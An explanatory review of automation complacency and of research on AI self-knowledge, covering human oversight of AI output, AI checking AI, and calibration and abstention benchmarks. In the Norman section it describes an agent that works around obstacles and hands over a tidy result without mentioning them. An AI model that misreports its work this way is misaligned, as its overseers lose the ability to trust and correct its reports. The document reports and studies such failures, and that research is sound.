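The example assumes that people check less. The main explanations for this come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described operators of industrial processes, with further examples from flight decks. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. But Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

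The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to someone reading an AI's report, who can take breaks and check at any pace. Another of Bainbridge's points applies better. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law is in much the same position, and a fluent wrong answer may well seem acceptable.

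In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the opposite error, disuse, as underusing an automated aid. Abandoning the 99.5% system after one embarrassing mistake would be disuse, and the office's own staff might then make far more than five errors. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. They also say that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use automation, so there is no fixed relationship between how reliable a system is and how much people check it. The shares in the invented example could be much too high or too low for a real office.

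Endsley, who set out the automation conundrum in 2017, describes it in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*: as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, its overseers become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over manually. Endsley attributes this to poor vigilance and misplaced trust, changes in the information people receive, and the difference between doing a task and passively watching it. Even an attentive person who did not do the work may not know enough about its current state to recognise that something is wrong.

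### Is the middle really the worst place to be?

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, comes closest to saying directly that partly reliable systems can do the most harm. He argued that the automation of the time had an intermediate level of intelligence that "tends to maximize difficulties". It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep people properly informed. His remedy was to make it either less intelligent or more so.

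One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to one side until it could no longer do so. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered control. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked on having to correct the plane more and more. The autopilot gave no such warning. Its corrections moved the control wheel, which the crew could have seen, but nothing drew their attention to it.

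Norman therefore blamed poor feedback, not automation itself. In support, he described a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The first officer failed to realise that the captain, who rarely answered callouts anyway, had become incapacitated. Norman's point about feedback applies closely to AI systems that do not report doubt. An agent that works around repeated obstacles and then delivers a tidy result without mentioning them is like the silent autopilot, and its user may learn of the trouble only when the result fails.

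However, aviation does not clearly support the stronger claim that partial automation increases total harm. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that people usually credited the automation. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about self-driving cars, Norman summarised the earlier paper as arguing that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there". But he also predicted that partly automated cars would reduce accidents and injuries overall, though the remaining accidents would be more severe. "Most dangerous" here refers mainly to what happens when the automation fails, so total harm can still decline if failures become rare enough.

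The time people have to react also matters. According to the talk, an airliner's crew may have several minutes to deal with a fault and may train in simulators every six months, while a driver has one or two seconds and little or no such training. In many uses of chatbots, people have hours or days to check the output, which should make these uses safer than partly automated cars. People have much less time to react when an agent can delete files or send payments while nobody is watching.

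### Rarer errors and fading skills

So far the catch rate has stayed at 90% for every system. It may fall as systems improve, because human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, a finding that *Flow-by-Flow* cites. If staff checked all the work of the 95% system, 5 errors would get through at a 90% catch rate and 20 at a 60% catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount of work.

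Bainbridge also observed that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who has watched an automated plant for years may take over as a novice, just when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. The first generation of supervisors had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

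*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts this into a formula. In its model, people gain skill from cases they work themselves and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. The gain is also proportional to the AI's failure rate. To keep their skill constant, people must work at least this share of cases:

minimum share = decay rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + decay rate)

Suppose, in another invented example, that the learning rate is ten times the decay rate. People would then have to work 25% of cases themselves if the AI failed on 30%, 67% if it failed on 5%, and 95% if it failed on 0.5%. At 95%, there would be little reason to have the AI. These results depend on the assumptions that practice teaches less when the AI fails less often and that checking the AI's work teaches people nothing. If people do learn something from checking, the requirement the paper calculates for radiology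 falls from 92% to 67%. The paper describes how much people learn from checking as the most valuable quantity to measure.

When real errors are rare, an organisation also has difficulty measuring how well its human reviewers catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors and testing reviewers with and without their automated checking tools. In the paper's illustration, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with an automated checker but only 50% without one. To catch 90% unaided, the organisation would need about 3.4 times as much human capability as it has. An organisation could therefore see a catch rate of about 90% without realising how much of it came from software. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors could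 have a similar effect unless reviewers know that some errors are tests.

### Users who see only average quality

In the invented office, staff knew roughly how reliable each system was. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers users who know a system's average quality but can't tell how reliable it is on the task in front of them. "Jagged" means that a model can do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same.

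Gans, an economist, places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line and has to estimate in between. The correct answer drifts unpredictably from one task to the next, so the AI's expected squared error at a given task is

distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right ÷ length of the gap

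The error is zero at a known point and largest midway between two known points. At the midpoint, it is 0.5 for a gap 2 units long and 2 for a gap 8 units long.

Users' tasks fall in long gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span a person is on while crossing averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the points are scattered randomly, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that tested one task from each gap would therefore show half the error that users experience.

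Relying on the AI for a task is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the amount of error at which the AI is no better than doing without it. q is smaller when the stakes are high and larger when the AI's work is easy to check. Users who see only the AI's average error must decide about all tasks at once. Gans calls the ratio of q to the average error R. These users rely on the AI for everything if R is at least 1 and for nothing if it is lower, so a small improvement in the AI can take them from not using it at all to using it for every task.

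At that threshold, Gans's formulas imply that the AI does more harm than good on about 39% of tasks. A user who could see the error on each task would use the AI only for the other 61%, for an average payoff of 0.34 per task. The blind user averages 0, and so loses 0.34 per task by relying on the AI in the wrong places. Below the threshold, the blind user doesn't use the AI and has no such loss. Above it, the loss shrinks quickly, to about 0.05 when the density of known points doubles. Losses from misplaced reliance therefore peak at middling reliability, even though nobody in the model becomes careless.

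At the threshold, the blind user breaks even, since good results on some tasks offset bad ones on others. A user who trusted the one-task-per-gap benchmark would do worse, because they would see half the true average error and start using the AI when R was only 0.5. Their average payoff at that point would be −1, a loss as large as the gain from a perfect answer.

Adding more known points, which is how Gans represents a larger or better-trained model, reduces the error everywhere but leaves the gaps as uneven as before relative to their average length. If the bridge builders doubled the number of supports, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Developers could instead fill the largest gaps, or give users a signal of the likely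 error on each task. Such a signal helps blind users most near the threshold, and helps less once the AI is reliable almost everywhere.

Real users rarely know as little about where a tool works as the users Gans describes, because they learn from experience. Gans also models this learning and finds that it is slow when tasks vary in many ways. The model is an argument about incentives and information, and its arrangement of tasks along a line isn't based on measurements of any real system. But it shows that improving a tool's average quality can attract users who are no better at recognising the cases it handles badly.

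### AI as a second checker

If people check too little, another AI could check for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts pressure to use AI this way, because computing power can expand the supply of AI work almost without limit, while human oversight cannot grow as fast. But if the checking AI fails in the same ways as the AI that did the work, the measured amount of checking can stay high while more errors get through, which the paper calls "false confidence".

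*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the opposite case for systems of modest ability. In its example, a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a hazard 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 20% for the person alone. A mediocre AI can therefore improve safety when it supplements people's work instead of replacing it.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since the result depends on whether errors overlap. If the AI missed every hazard that the person missed, it would add nothing. The gain also depends on the person looking as carefully as before. If the AI's presence reduced the person's success rate from 80% to 50%, the two together would miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of hazards, the same share the person would have missed alone.

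### How serious the risk is for advanced AI

If harm peaks at intermediate reliability, better AI might solve the problem for any fixed set of tasks, because a system that is 99.9% reliable on them makes few errors for users to miss. Norman similarly argued that full automation would solve the problem in cars, and that the danger lay in the transition to it. But as users give stronger models harder work, a model can move past intermediate reliability on old tasks and return to it on new ones.

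Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), argue that weak metacognition underlies AI's failures to cope with new situations, explain its decisions, cooperate and act safely. By metacognition they mean the strategies a mind uses to manage its other strategies, such as noticing what it doesn't know, looking for missing information and checking whether a result is plausible. They say the main safety risk for now is that systems people rely on will fail them, and give a shoddy surgical robot and incompetent tax advice as examples. Calibrated confidence and continual self-monitoring could help a system anticipate such failures. But they regard calibration as only a narrow part of what is missing, because many real problems have no single right answer against which to score confidence. Their article is an opinion piece that reasons largely by analogy with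 human wisdom, so the common cause it proposes is plausible but untested there.

The stakes rise if developers use AI to do AI safety research. An AI could produce a convincing but mistaken argument that a new training method is safe, without any intent to deceive, and developers might build several later systems on it. No test suite can settle whether such an argument is sound. In the invented example, this would correspond to a catch rate that is low from the start, so there may be no peak. Even careful checking would miss many errors, and people would struggle to learn how reliable the system was.

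A competent AI might notice general overconfidence and correct it by comparing its past predictions with the results and adjusting for the difference. People can do this too, yet general overconfidence still shows up in many kinds of experiment. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that feedback about failures reduced overconfidence in some models but removed it in none. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would also not improve discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

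Even if general overconfidence proves easy to correct, poor judgement would remain where data are scarce. Nobody can collect a thousand past cases of an AI building its more capable successor, or of a particular kind of large-scale biological engineering. Data can also be scarce because outcomes are hard to observe, or because changed circumstances have made a question matter for the first time. In these areas, which are the long gaps in Gans's model, users and the AI have had the fewest chances to learn.

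People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some doubt the value of work on the first AI systems able to cause a catastrophe, because more capable systems with different weaknesses will soon replace them. Others answer that an early system could make an irreversible mistake before it is replaced, and that every developer would want better ways to recognise risky overconfidence. Much depends on whether AI systems get better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions faster than they gain the power to take consequential ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured slow gains in agents' reliability, which gives some reason for concern, though benchmark tasks are very different from catastrophic decisions.

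Better self-knowledge would not reduce every risk. Some forms of misuse and misalignment depend on an AI judging which actions will succeed, and Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge currently limits these.

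## Model tests: confidence and abstention on questions

A model's ability to judge its own limits is easiest to test on short questions with known answers. Researchers can ask the model how likely each answer is to be right and compare its stated confidence with its success rate. They can also give it the option to decline, then count how often it gives a wrong answer instead.

### Confidence on six sets of questions

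Michael and colleagues used the first method on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They preregistered a set of analyses. For most questions, the model reasoned briefly in text, chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. Across the question sets, the models were on average 88% confident in their preferred answer and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

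The gap varied widely between question sets. The table averages the paper's results over the 11 models, and negative figures mean underconfidence.

| Question set | Task | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
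| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Rating answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of questions. BoolQ alone supplied 2,503 of the 6,298 questions left after data cleaning. Pooling all 6,298 from the paper's per-model results gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both figures are lower than the published averages, but the gap between them is also 9 points. On science questions alone, the same models would have appeared slightly underconfident.

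The difficulty of a question set also depends on the model. Four of the 11 models solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, had higher stated confidence than o3 (89% versus 82%) but solved far fewer of the puzzles (34% versus 97%).

When cleaning the data, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The study therefore shows how confident models are when they have to answer, but little about when they would abstain.

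For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, the researchers also compared stated confidence with the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Stated confidence was usually a little better calibrated, and the probabilities were generally higher. One reason is that a model that has just written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning will give option C a very high probability. Reasoning in text therefore makes these probabilities harder to interpret than in the early tests, when models chose an option immediately.

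### Judging an answer already given

In HaluEval, the models read a short passage, a question and an answer that they had not written, though the prompt said they had. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so a model that spotted every false one would have averaged 52% confidence. o3 averaged 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02. But a model that gave 52% to every answer would also do well on both measures, so these figures can't show how well o3 picked out the false answers.

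Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45. Even if it had given 100% to every true answer, it would have averaged about 91% on the false ones. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. It stated that the model had answered to the best of its ability and told it not to change the answer or its reasoning, which Sonnet 4 may have treated as an instruction to stand by the answer. But all 11 models received the same prompt, and nine averaged between 54% and 77%.

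### LifeEval and questions of known difficulty

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same, which comparing a trivia quiz with a logic test does not do. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely that guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. In the paper's sample exchange, the model guesses 78 for an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with 35% confidence that this is within five years of the truth.

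No real person's death is needed to score the answer, because US Social Security life tables give the true probability:

chance of being right = sum, over every age from (guess − margin) to (guess + margin), of: chance of living to that age × chance of dying at that age

The tables also show the best possible guess for each question, so the researchers know how hard the question is before any model attempts it. Even these guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

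The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but much less than the true probability did. With a margin of one year, they were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the true probability was 92.0%.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. The two groups guessed ages about equally well, with average scores of 54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models, so the gap must come mostly from how well the models judged their own guesses.

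The reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and probably in many models' training data. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check each response for signs that the model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of o3's, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Among responses with no such evidence, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, but three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 responses left. The best remaining evidence is from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which almost never showed signs of using the tables and had an ECE of 0.037 on 692 responses. GPT-4o, the best chat model with a similar number of responses, had an ECE of 0.084.

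Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The chat group included Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, while the reasoning group had no models that small. The prompt also asked every model to reason before answering. Training on long reasoning may improve calibration, but so may larger size or newer training data.

### Is the hard-easy pattern a statistical artefact?

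Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean, a statistical artefact. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. Its confidence averages 70%, which matches its overall accuracy. But its confidence varies only half as much as its accuracy, from 60% on the hard questions to 80% on the easy ones. It therefore appears overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones, though it has no general tendency to overrate itself.

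Sorting questions by difficulty can create the same appearance. If researchers call a question hard because models got it wrong, some questions will end up in the hard group through bad luck, and the models' confidence on those will look too high. LifeEval avoids this problem by basing difficulty on life tables, and the pattern still appeared there, so sorting can't be the whole cause. The limits of the probability scale could still contribute, because when the true probability is 9.6%, an estimate has much more room to be too high than too low.

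Models also differed widely in how strongly they showed this pattern. The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was nearly the same whether its guess had to be within one year or 20. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053, perhaps partly because it knew the tables.

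A stated 34% misleads users when the true figure is below 10%, whether or not the cause is statistical. The cause does affect the remedy. Subtracting 9 points from every estimate would remove the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found, but it would make the models even more underconfident on science questions and reading passages. Their estimates need to vary more with the difficulty of the question.

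### Confidence Bench and newer models

The models in that study were already old by late 2026. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several from early 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers wrote all the questions by hand, in four categories of 50. The first category tests spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The second requires exact arithmetic, and the third asks for specific words from well-known books. The fourth has "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

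The paper ranks models by Brier score, where lower is better. A person who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, but this comparison is harsh. Random guesses are wrong three times in four, so a stated 25% is seldom far off, while it is harder to predict which answers will be right for a model that gets about two-thirds of them right. A fairer baseline, shown in the last column below, is the score each model would have got if its stated confidence in every answer had equalled its overall accuracy.

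| | Right | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

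Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random guesser but better than it would have with constant confidence, so its estimates carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimates were much worse than useless, because nearly all of them were either close to 25% or above 80% and bore little relation to whether its answers were right. The two leading models tied because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, while Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence, but one person is a very weak basis for comparing humans with models.

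Calibration improved with each release of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in the study. Sonnet's score fell from 0.251 to 0.183 and then 0.145 between versions 4 and 4.6 (lower is better). But Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, came last, so newer models are not always better calibrated. More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. Its score at high effort was 0.121, which differs from the standard result by no more than the variation between runs.

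Two features of the design may make some models look better than they are. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to quote words from books, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so a model that would have been confidently wrong did better by refusing. The unknowable questions were also partly guessable. Strong models gave about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, which the paper counts as underconfidence. The volunteer got 28% of them right. Models may have picked up clues from the answer options or from general knowledge of things like kiosks.

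### When the model may decline to answer

In Confidence Bench, a model had to choose an option even when it could only guess. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

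A separate model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units (Btu) per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports two figures besides accuracy:

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

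hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is thus the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the true one. Kalai and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong grading rewards models for guessing in such cases.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a revised version with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, and corrected some of the rest, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination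 rate of 11%, which imply about 58.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones per 100.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.5 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4.5 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 68 | 58.5 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

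Fable 5.1 leads if errors carry no penalty, and Carbon leads once the penalty exceeds about half a point per error. A penalty of 3 points would suit a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. At that penalty, Fable 5.1 scores barely higher than a model that never answers, because its 22 errors subtract 66 of the 68 points it earns for right answers.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It therefore got at most about 48 questions in 100 right and between 2 and 4 wrong. With 48 right and 2 wrong, its net score would be 46, the same as Fable 5.1's. If each wrong answer took off 3 points, however, it would score 42 and Fable 5.1 only 2. Which of the two models is better therefore depends almost entirely on how much harm a wrong answer does.

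### Reading the hallucination rate

A model's hallucination rate is different from the share of its answers that are false. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69%, but of the roughly 90 answers it gave per 100 questions that were clearly right or wrong, 22 were wrong, or 24%. For Carbon, about 7% of such answers were wrong. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but it got only 16% of questions right. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of questions, and more than half of its definite answers were false. The share of definite answers that are false is the more useful figure for deciding whether to believe an answer, but AA-Omniscience does not make it a headline result.

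The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the ten questions it left blank or got partly right, it would have 78 right answers and the same 22 wrong ones. The rate would still rise from 69% to 100%, because every question it failed to get right would now be an error.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy on the original question set was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives about 23.8 wrong answers per 100 questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0 for Fable 5. The newer model thus gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100, so the net scores were level, though a customer who compared only accuracy would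 have seen an improvement.

A low hallucination rate does not prove good self-knowledge either, because a model can lower it by declining more questions of every kind. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. Argon declined or only partly answered roughly half of the questions or more, and the published figures can't show how many of those it would have got right. Making it guess on all of them would help to show this. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess on a different test, few of the extra guesses were right, so it had mostly declined questions it could not answer.

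### A year of change

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

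General ability predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that Jackson and colleagues rank below the frontier for general tasks, had a better net score than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. The top model also varied by subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

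Google's models have changed the most since then. Gemini 3 Pro, released shortly after the benchmark, had a hallucination rate of 88%, no lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Within about a year, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were at 11% and 4%. The revised questions can hardly explain this drop, since most models score lower on them. Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates in 2025, with Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%, but its Fable 5.1 is now at about 69%. A developer can evidently reduce a strong model's guessing greatly within a year or let it grow.

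Rankings may now give developers more reason to reduce hallucination. In 2025, Artificial Analysis's main index of model intelligence did not include AA-Omniscience. By late 2026, accuracy on the benchmark made up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate another 5%, with a lower rate scoring higher. Accuracy still has twice the weight, but wrong guesses now lower a model's score.

The questions are deliberately difficult, and their writers tested them on leading models to make sure they were, so these figures don't represent everyday error rates. Most chatbot users ask easier questions, but most also don't begin by telling the model that abstaining is better than being wrong. Without that instruction, a model may guess more.

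### Forecasting events

Some AI systems estimate the probabilities of events in the world very well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the best forecasting bots statistically tied with a team of professional forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran the comparison on questions from May to August 2026.

Differences between the two tasks may explain why this result seems at odds with the overconfidence in question tests. A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event from news, past frequencies and other people's predictions, while a model estimating whether its own answer is right has to judge its memory or reasoning, which much less has been written about. LifeEval is in between, since a model can calculate the right confidence from facts about how long people live, and the reasoning models did well on it. Skill at forecasting should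 therefore help most where a model's success depends on outside facts with a known track record. It may help little when the model has misremembered a legal case and nothing in its context points to the mistake.

### Search, longer work and real users

All the AA-Omniscience results come from models working from memory. Search would supply many of the missing facts, so it might help a model like Argon, which often declines to answer, more than one that answers from memory without looking. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with less knowledge may suit work with search tools, because they can search when they don't know the answer, but they did not test this. Searching well also takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", where a model should search for "Model Context Protocol" but could easily waste effort on "Multi Client Persistence".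 A test without tools can't detect errors in choosing what to search for or in reading the results.

A short question also has one answer, which the model has to assess only once. On a long task, it has to estimate its chances of success before the obstacles are clear, and again as it works. Good calibration on trivia may not carry over to long tasks.

These tests also do not involve anyone who acts on the answers. For every 100 benchmark questions, a user of Fable 5.1 would receive about 22 false answers and 68 true ones. A user of Carbon would receive four or five false answers and up to 37 replies that left the question open. The Carbon user is safer if they look up the missing answers. If they get tired of these replies and ask a model that always answers, they may end up with more errors than the Fable 5.1 user.

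## Model tests: predicting success on coding and agent tasks

Someone who gives an agent an hour of programming work would like to know the chance of success before it starts, and again when it reports that it has finished. In tests with short questions, a model mostly rates an answer it has just chosen. Predicting success before starting a task is a different skill, because the model has no result to examine and must judge the task and its own ability. Researchers have studied this mainly with code, which either passes a set of tests or fails it.

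### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. They showed each model a task, told it not to start solving yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in one attempt. They also warned it that predicting success and then failing would be very bad. Separately, the same model attempted the task.

All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated how many tasks they would solve. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, giving somewhat higher estimates to those they went on to solve. In the Llama and GPT families, stronger models were no better at this than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

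The researchers turned reasoning off so that models would forecast from a first impression, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. In ordinary use, with reasoning on, such a model would have more chance to detect a difficulty.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues next examined how the models act on their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A solution that passed every test earned $1, and one that failed any test cost $1. Because the possible gain and loss were equal, a contract was worth taking when the chance of success was above 50%.

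The researchers built the contracts from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts in a set of nine, so exactly half of all the contracts were solvable. A model would therefore make nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract. A model that predicted perfectly would earn an average of $4.50 per nine contracts.

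This design left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, so a model could do well by recognising tasks that are hard for all models, without any ability to judge its own particular strengths.

After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see the earlier contracts. The prompt also included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted contracts less and less often, about half the time by the fifth contract, and began to make money. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

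Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Its AUROC stayed about the same, and its average estimate remained above 50%. Being more selective helps only if a model can already rank contracts to some extent. A model that accepts half the contracts at random still makes nothing. If it accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it also accepts half, but it earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract. Sonnet 3.5 had some ability to rank contracts from the start, but had accepted too many to benefit from it.

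### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

A model might lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a cut-off in the estimated chance of success could separate the contracts each model accepted from those it declined, allowing the cut-off to vary with how much money the model had made so far. Nearly all decisions fitted such a cut-off, so the models were approximately rational in acting on their estimates. Accepting a contract with an estimated 85% chance of success would be a good decision if the estimate were right, but the true chance was much lower.

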